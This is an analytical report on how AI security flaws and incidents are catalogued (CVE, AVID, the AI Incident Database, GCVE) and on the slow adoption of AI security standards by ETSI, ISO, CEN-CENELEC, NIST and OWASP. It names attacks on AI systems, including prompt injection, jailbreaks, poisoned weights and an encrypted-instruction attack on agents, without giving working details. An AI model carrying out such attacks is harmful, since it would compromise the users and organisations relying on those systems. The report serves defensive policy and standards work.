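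The paper gives the membership inference attack on Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services as an example of a flaw that traditional databases overlook. It attributes the flaw partly to the services returning the full set of probabilities for every answer. Suggested remedies include returning only the most likely answers or rounding the probabilities, which would change the service rather than what the model has learned. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE ID for revealing its scores in much the same way, so CVE could probably have handled this flaw too.

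*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2026), by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, focuses on incidents and offers a better case for separation. They interviewed 12 experts about what an AI incident report should contain, and built a taxonomy that describes vulnerabilities and incidents separately. Each vulnerability can be linked to several incidents, and vice versa. For instance, one poisoned dataset could lead to incidents at five companies, and one theft of files could involve both a prompt injection and a missing permission check.

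The vulnerability part of the report covers the model's version, its intended use and the origin of its data, weights and code. It can also include the developer's instructions to the model. The incident part covers the defences in place, the attacker's intent, the resulting harm and whether other systems could be affected. A CVE record has no standard place for most facts about an incident.

To test the taxonomy, three of the paper's authors independently labelled five incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement. ChatGPT's agreement with the human labellers was lower, at about 0.55, so the paper recommends using language models only to assist people.

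Five incidents are too few to show that strangers would label reports consistently. The authors also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, which is what the recipient of a warning most needs to know. Early reviewers found the taxonomy bureaucratic, and it does not yet cover AI agents. Even so, ETSI, a European standards organisation, is basing a standard on it.

A separate scheme may be no broader than an existing list. Bieringer and colleagues count something as an AI security incident only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability and causes a listed type of harm. They exclude unethical uses of AI that involve no attacker, so a biased hiring model would have to be reported elsewhere. They also say that a separate registry would need people to review and label reports, as CNAs do for CVE.

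### How separate registries have fared

Several AI registries already exist, so we can check whether people use them. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine in July 2026. The table shows the six largest of those that record more than deepfakes.

| Registry | Main content | Entries | Data that software can read | Links to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | AI incidents of all kinds | Over 16,600 | Yes | No |
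| Huntr | Ordinary security bugs in AI software | Over 2,300 | No | Yes |
| AI Risk Database | Security flaws in AI | Over 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | Security, ethics and performance flaws | Over 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms involving AI | Over 1,500 | Yes | No |
| LVE | Reproducible flaws in language models | 136 | Yes | No |

Most of the nine registries depend on published media articles, so the largest totals do not mean that many people report flaws to them. Only three contain incidents that others can reproduce. News coverage usually comes after the harm and seldom identifies the exact model version, so it is of limited use for warning other users.

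AVID's progress is hard to judge. The 40 vulnerabilities that Krawczyk and colleagues counted on its website all date from 2022 and 2023, although two of its ten reports are from 2025. The much higher count by Bieringer and colleagues may include downloadable records that are missing from the website's main lists. AVID is open source and relies on contributors, which keeps its costs low but makes steady coverage difficult.

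The AI Incident Database has grown more steadily. It had 1,366 incidents in March 2026 and more than 1,500 by July, according to the two reviews. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it with help from community contributors. A member of the collaborative's staff and an employee of Palo Alto Networks both co-wrote the paper by Bieringer and colleagues, which suggests that supporters of different options can work together.

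According to Krawczyk and colleagues, nearly every record in the AI Incident Database includes a description, a date, the organisation that used the system and the people harmed, but many lack the technical cause. A regulator could use these records to see which harms keep recurring, but a hospital could not use them to check whether its own software has a certain flaw.

The OECD's monitor has a more secure sponsor, since the OECD is an organisation of governments. The monitor is large enough to be useful for studying trends, but it has no links to CVE. Mozilla's 0DIN pays researchers for flaws they find in generative AI models. A bounty can bring in new findings before anyone is harmed, but only as long as the sponsor keeps paying.

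Seven of the nine registries let people export data, and five can connect directly to other software. That is enough for research, and Krawczyk and colleagues think threat-intelligence platforms could use AVID's entries. But there is little sign that ordinary scanners use any of these registries, or that governments set deadlines based on them. Scanners would also need the exact names of affected products, which news reports rarely include.

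The existing registries are therefore evidence that people will collect AI flaws and incidents outside CVE, but not that security teams will act on the results. This lack of evidence is the best objection to a new registry. Its operators would have to persuade suppliers to report flaws, toolmakers to read its records and customers to care about its IDs, all at the same time.

### What newer vulnerability lists kept from CVE

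Two recent European projects avoided much of this problem. The EU Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, is a new list built around CVE IDs. At a conference in August 2026, ENISA's Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho said it did not duplicate CVE's work, and Microsoft's Elizabeth Eigner saw no current risk of two rival systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A company can look up the same ID in the EU database and in CVE, so it does not have to change how it tracks flaws.

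GCVE, which Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL coordinates, is more independent. Its numbering authorities can issue their own IDs without getting blocks of numbers from a central organisation. But it reserves authority number 0 for existing CVE records, so the React bug becomes GCVE-0-2025-55182. People who adopt GCVE can therefore keep using everything already in CVE.

AI registries cannot copy this method exactly. The two European lists and CVE all describe vulnerabilities in products, so one ID can usually refer to the same vulnerability in all three. A record in an AI registry may instead describe an attack that works on ten products, or an event that involved three vulnerabilities, so the registry needs its own IDs and a list of related CVE IDs in each record.

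For example, Adversa's attack with encrypted instructions worked on both xAI's agent and Google's Gemini. A registry would have one entry for the technique, with the systems tested, the dates and the success rates. If either company assigned a CVE ID to the flaw in its own product, the entry would link to it. Customers who started from the CVE record could learn how the attack works, and other developers could test their own agents against it.

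The best argument for a bridge is that people can describe each flaw in the list that suits it and still find related information elsewhere. FLARE-AI already does something similar when a finder submits a report. CVE would need few changes because its records can include links to public sources. The 2026 U.S. Senate bill would create an extended CVE and a new incident database, but it does not require the database to include CVE IDs, which would be an easy requirement to add.

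The main objection to a bridge is that somebody has to maintain the links. A CNA may reject an ID after the registry has linked to it, or a supplier may fix its product without telling the registry. Translating categories is even harder because the labels in CWE, OWASP and AVID do not match. A bridge would be easier to maintain if it linked individual records and did not try to convert every label. The CVE record could remain the authority on affected products and fixes, while the registry kept the description of the attack and the test results. Neither would then need to copy and update the other's information.

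A bridge also means paying for two organisations. Building on a registry that already links to CVE, such as AVID, would probably cost less than starting another. Not depending entirely on CVE also has some benefit. Lisa Olson of Microsoft told the August conferences that CVE has to "rise to the moment" to stop a competitor from replacing it. Katie Noble of Intel, who sits on the CVE Board, did not think CVE could keep up with the current volume. If they are right, a registry with its own IDs could keep working while CVE recovered.

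### Where each type of flaw belongs

Where a flaw should be listed depends mostly on who can act on it. Customers need a CVE ID when they must update a product or delete a file. Developers need a description of the attack technique when each must test their own model. The most important readers of a report on a biased system may be regulators, buyers and the people it treats unfairly, few of whom use vulnerability scanners.

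Poisoned weights are the most disputed case. NVIDIA would leave most of them to supply chain security, while Palo Alto Networks wants them in a CVE-like catalogue. These approaches can work together, because supply chain checks can block a malicious file but cannot warn people who already have it. A CVE ID makes sense when someone has tampered with a legitimate model, because users of that model already know its name and can replace the altered copy. For a model that was malicious from the start, a list of file hashes would be quicker to update and require no change to CVE's rules.

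Jailbreaks that work on many models need a registry with restricted access to the full prompts. Reports of bias need less secrecy, and publishing the test sentences would help buyers repeat the test on their own systems.

| Type of flaw | Best home | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code that serves a model | CVE | The software has an owner, numbered versions and usually a patch |
| Prompt injection in a product | CVE, with a link to a registry entry on the technique | The supplier can restrict what the product does, and other developers can learn from the attack |
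| Jailbreak that works on many models | AI registry, with CVE IDs only for products where it exposes data or misuses tools | Each developer has to test its own model, and most jailbreaks do not meet CVE's definition |
| Poisoned weights | CVE for a tampered copy of a legitimate model; a list of malicious files for a model built to do harm | Users can remove an exact file, but CVE is not meant to catalogue malware |
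| Harmful bias | AVID for a repeatable flaw; the AI Incident Database for harm that has occurred | There may be no attacker or patch, and the evidence has to reach people outside security teams |

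## Getting a new AI security standard adopted

A registry for jailbreaks, a severity score for agents or a CVE rule about poisoned datasets is of little use until many organisations adopt the same one. They usually do so through a standard, a document that describes a shared way of doing something. Companies can ignore most standards, so a standard's influence depends on who approved it and who asks companies to follow it.

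A proposal has to get through four stages, and different obstacles arise at each.

| Stage | Main obstacles | How they show |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation accepts the work | Unclear remit, rival frameworks | Members ask whether the subject is theirs, or two organisations write separate documents |
| Members agree on terms | Disputed definitions, few AI specialists | The scope changes between drafts, and drafts arrive late |
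| Members approve the text | Slow consensus | Comments and votes add months or years |
| Toolmakers and buyers use it | Fees, changes that break existing tools, no duty to comply | Old formats stay in use, and people choose free alternatives or do nothing |

The established security lists have already run into some of these obstacles. The CVE Program's AI working group could not agree on which flaws should get an ID, and it has not published its playbook. MITRE finished CWE 5.0 but has to offer an older format alongside it while other companies update their tools.

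### From a UK code to a European standard

The quickest recent case began in January 2025, when the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, the European standards organisation that is also working on AI incident reports, based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code and announced it on 23 April (ETSI, 2025). The specification covers an AI system's life from design to disposal. Its 13 core principles expand into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track.

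ETSI then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which required a wider vote. National standards organisations reviewed the text and approved it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. The public enquiry ran from 25 September to 24 November 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard two weeks later, on 8 December. Going from UK code to European Standard took about 11 months, not counting the time the UK government spent writing the code.

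techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA. ETSI therefore did not have to begin by arguing about what AI security includes.

ETSI also avoided choosing between rival frameworks. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists 25 other documents as useful reading, including MITRE's ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and Google's Secure AI Framework, but does not require users to follow any of them. Each principle begins with references to the relevant documents. A company that already organises its defences around ATLAS can keep doing so.

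The ETSI standard was easy to agree on because it lacks detail. One of its principles is to document data, models and prompts, but this helps a company trace a poisoned model only if developers use the same names. ETSI has also published a guide with examples (TR 104 128) and a specification for assessing whether a system meets the standard (TS 104 216), but neither can replace a shared naming scheme.

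National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's organisation, EVS, made it valid from 31 December 2025. The EVS catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), offers the document as a free download and lists no related EU law, so a company that ignores the standard breaks no EU rule by doing so.

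The UK code has the same limitation. In *AI security is the new zero-day, and we're not ready*, the security practitioner Richard Beck argues that the code should be mandatory for critical industries. A mandate would give hospitals and power companies a reason to act, but lawmakers would have to define compliance more precisely. If the code had needed that precision from the start, agreement might have taken much longer.

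### Four years for ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and IEC, which publish standards for use worldwide, took much longer over a similar subject. ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on security threats to AI systems. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the committee began work in 2022. It then went through these steps:

- The vote on the committee's own draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to ISO/IEC (2024).
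- The vote on the draft international standard closed on 10 July 2025, according to ISO/IEC (2025).
- The text reached the final draft stage on 12 March 2026, as ISO/IEC (2026) records.
- ISO/IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026.

More than a year therefore passed between the close of the 2025 vote and publication. *AI security standard 27090*, another post on the specialist site ISO27001security, attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on a worthwhile standard.

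The 2024 draft of the standard covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the published version covers threats and "compromises" specific to AI. A compromise normally requires an attacker, but a system can fail without one, as when its training data leads it to treat some applicants unfairly. The final wording is therefore close to the traditional view of a vulnerability, and fits AI vulnerabilities better than the wider category of flaws. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents such as bugs and design mistakes.

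The finished standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, the damage it can do, and how to detect and reduce it. This is useful to a security manager who is new to AI, but it is not much for four years of work. Specialists could have found most of these attack types in the NIST taxonomy or ATLAS.

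Readers may also have to pay for a standard. DIN, Germany's standards organisation, offered the final draft, ISO/IEC FDIS 27090, from €233.60. That price matters little to a bank, but a volunteer who maintains a small agent toolkit may prefer OWASP's free guidance. A paywall also makes a standard less useful as a shared reference. Anyone can look up a CWE number from a vulnerability record for free, but only people with a copy of ISO/IEC 27090 could look up a paragraph cited from it.

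### Why the AI Act's standards are late

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used for hiring and credit assessment, to protect those systems against attacks such as data poisoning. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from recognised standards organisations. Providers do not have to use these standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standards cover.

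For the Act's high-risk rules, the Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings the legal benefit only once it is referenced there.

The Commission made its request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, three years and five months after the request, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* identifies the standard as EN 18286, on quality management. The others were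 still in development.

The most important standard for AI vulnerabilities is prEN 18282, which covers cybersecurity. According to DIN's *prEN 18282*, the project began on 2 October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's request. The draft was due to go out for public enquiry in August 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026. The standard's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), gave a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, which would be 44 months after the request.

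Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives several reasons for the delays. The subject is complex, the standards organisations have limited resources, and JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory. The Act also calls for standards in areas that have no established good practice. The last reason seems the most important for security. A committee can require a website to check a user's password because programmers know how to do that, but nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection.

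Some techniques may not be available for every type of system, so the draft of prEN 18282 allows a provider to use a different measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This avoids requiring measures that a provider cannot implement, but two providers with the same weakness could document different measures and both claim to comply. How well this works will depend largely on how strictly assessors judge the justifications.

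The committee also had to work with conflicting definitions. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For "cybersecurity risk", the draft adapts the EU Cyber Resilience Act's definition, which concerns loss or disruption caused by an incident. If an attacker made a hiring system reject qualified applicants, the employer's loss might be small even though the harm to the applicants was serious, so an assessor could judge the risk differently depending on the definition. The draft keeps both definitions and adds a note that other EU laws define risk slightly differently.

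The draft is organized around the attacks that the Act names: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". For each, it sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. A single section at the end, about a page long, covers threats to generative AI, including large language models. Prompt injection probably now matters more to most companies than some of the attacks with longer sections, but a committee writing standards for a law has to start with the attacks the law lists.

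ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Smith observes that existing international standards do not cover everything in the Act, which suggests a good reason for declining. But as a result, a company selling AI worldwide may have to compare European and international documents on the same subject.

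### How the delay helped to move the law

By April 2025 the Commission was considering what to do if the standards were late. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers. Smith notes that other industries have had to manage without standards. Until the EU recognised a cybersecurity standard for radio equipment in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments because they could not assess their own products.

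In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already working on the standards would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the organisations could publish it without the final formal vote, and would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

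This saves time at the approval stage, but a mistake that someone points out during the enquiry may still appear in the published standard. CEN and CENELEC relied on experts who were already active in the committee, presumably because newcomers would have needed months to learn the subject and the procedures.

The measures came too late to keep the original timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

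The amendment's preamble says that compliance became more burdensome than expected because of the "delayed preparation of standards" and because EU countries were late to set up national authorities and systems for assessing products. The missing standards were therefore one cause of the postponement, but it is hard to say whether legislators would have moved the dates for that reason alone.

The new timetable is still fairly tight. If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027 as planned, the first deadline will be less than 11 months away. In that time, the Commission has to review the standard and providers have to change their systems. A company that waits until the standard is listed in the Official Journal before starting could run out of time.

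### NIST's two unfinished documents

In the United States, NIST is writing two sets of guidance on AI security. The first adapts SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already use. A control might be a rule about who can change a file. A control overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system, so an AI overlay could apply that rule to a model's weights.

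NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes overlays for using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST published the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and planned to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project page still listed no public draft in early December 2026, nearly 16 months after the concept paper.

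The page shows that NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's title in October. NIST later made the same change in its draft taxonomy of attacks.

The other document is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and the use of AI in attacks. NIST released a concept paper in February 2025 and held a workshop in April. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published the preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but does not appear to have released it yet.

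More than 6,500 people contributed through NIST's "community of interest", according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025). But the preliminary draft has only nine named authors, seven of them from MITRE, which also runs ATLAS, CWE and the CVE Program. Thousands of comments can improve a draft, but a small team still has to read them and decide what to change. Other AI security projects often need the people best qualified to do that work.

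NIST's experience partly supports Palo Alto Networks' view that using existing infrastructure is the fastest way to get a standard accepted. Federal agencies already know SP 800-53, so they should find an overlay easier to adopt than an unfamiliar framework. But basing the overlays on SP 800-53 has not made them quick to write, so the advantage comes only after publication.

The table compares the official projects as of early December 2026.

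| Document | Starting point | Status | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | UK code, January 2025 | Adopted December 2025 | 11 months |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Committee work, 2022 | Published October 2026 | About 4 years |
| EN 18286 (quality management) | Commission request, May 2023 | Published October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) | Commission request, May 2023 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | 3 years 8 months, if on time |
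| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Outline only | Nearly 16 months so far |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper, February 2025 | Preliminary draft | 22 months so far |

The starting points differ, since ETSI began with a finished code while the Commission made its request before the AI Act was law. Still, the order is roughly what one would expect given the difficulty of each job. ETSI agreed on broad principles with no legal effect, while CEN and CENELEC have to write requirements that can protect a company from a regulator.

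### The faster route through industry groups

OWASP moves much faster than ISO. Its volunteers began work on the Top 10 for language model applications in May 2023 and published the first version that August. ISO's committee had started a year earlier but would not publish its standard until 2026. For a company about to launch a chatbot in late 2023, a rough list with prompt injection at the top was far more useful than waiting for a careful standard.

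The Coalition for Secure AI follows a similar approach with more corporate support. It started in July 2024 with members including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OASIS, the standards organisation that maintains STIX, hosts it. The coalition's members write guidance and share tools on subjects such as the AI supply chain and secure agent design. They can publish when they agree, without waiting for dozens of national organisations to vote.

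The coalition's members also build many of these systems, so they can try out a recommendation before publishing it, whereas a national standards committee may have to rely on whichever companies choose to send an expert. If the coalition agreed on a format for describing a tampered model, for example, a few members could use it in products that reach a large share of the market.

A coalition paper or an OWASP list has less authority than a formal standard. Following either does not give a company the AI Act's presumption of compliance, and a customer in a dispute could fairly ask who approved it. The companies that write the guidance also have an interest in its content. A group of model developers might prefer to make application builders responsible for prompt injection, much as NVIDIA wants CVE IDs assigned to applications rather than models. Application builders and the public would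 have less chance to object than in a formal enquiry.

Documents produced quickly also change often, as OWASP's Top 10 does. Frequent changes suit advice but are awkward for contracts and scanners, which may still refer to an old version. A group can reduce this problem by giving each entry a permanent number, as CWE does.

Official standards also draw on faster work by industry. EN 304 223 refers to the OWASP AI Exchange and Google's framework, so ETSI could use industry's ideas without asking national organisations to approve every detail. An industry group can find out what works while the formal committee is still deciding on its scope.

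### Signs that people use a standard

Publication and endorsement are weak evidence that a standard is being used. Estonia's endorsement of EN 304 223 shows that a national standards organisation accepted the text. A company can still download the standard and never change its systems. Stronger evidence would be a hospital that requires suppliers to meet the standard, a scanner that checks some of its provisions, or a survey of how many developers follow it. ISO/IEC 27090 was published less than two months ago, so it is too early to expect much evidence of this kind.

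Adoption of the older AI schemes has been mixed. CNAs seldom use CWE's AI entries, and AIVSS has little visible support beyond OWASP and its partners. But everyone who fills in the FLARE-AI form uses OWASP's categories, perhaps unknowingly.

People seem most likely to use a standard when somebody else's decision depends on it. Scanners and CISA's deadlines create demand for CVE IDs in this way. The AI Act should do the same for prEN 18282, since most providers will find it easier to follow the standard than to prove compliance another way. Organisations outside government face no such pressure to use NIST's overlays. NIST's notice of the concept paper describes the overlays as fully specified sets of controls, but NIST has told organisations they may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

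### Whether slowness protects quality and trust

Defenders of formal standards reasonably argue that the slow process is justified because a bad standard can do lasting damage. Thousands of companies may build products around it before anyone notices the mistake. Wide consultation also helps rivals accept the result, so an American company and a European regulator may both trust the same text. ETSI argues that review and a vote by national standards organisations strengthened the authority of EN 304 223 in markets around the world.

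The argument for giving the public time to read standards and object to them is strongest for the AI Act, because two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing what amounts to law. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about how they write the Act's standards, citing a court ruling that treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

But much of the delay has little to do with public scrutiny. Germany's enquiry on prEN 18282 lasted two months, from 15 May to 15 July 2026 (DIN, 2026), about as long as the enquiry on EN 304 223. The project had by then been running for 19 months. Experts spent some of that time on useful argument, but some was probably spent waiting for the few people who could write the draft. Paying more specialists could shorten that wait without reducing the time the public has to comment.

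A long process isn't necessarily fair either. In the same complaint, the group said that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely, with seven officials registered as observers, and reviews every standard before giving it legal effect. But when the group had earlier asked which organisations the experts worked for, the Commission said it had no documents showing this.

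The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness. Delay may favour large companies, because they can afford to send an expert to meetings for four years and a small charity usually cannot. Publishing the experts' employers would increase trust more than another year of meetings would.

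The amount of delay worth accepting depends on the consequences of an error in the text. A legal requirement should go through a full enquiry and a vote, because a mistake could keep a safe product off the market or let a dangerous one on. A list of attack names or an optional field in a vulnerability record can start as a trial version, since its maintainers can correct mistakes later. They would need to keep old identifiers working and give toolmakers notice of changes so that corrections don't break existing software.

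ETSI's two-step process is a practical compromise. Companies could use the technical specification from April 2025, more than seven months before the full standard was ready, and national organisations still got to vote on the standard. ETSI could do the same with its planned standard for AI incident reports. A year of trial use would test the labels before the vote.
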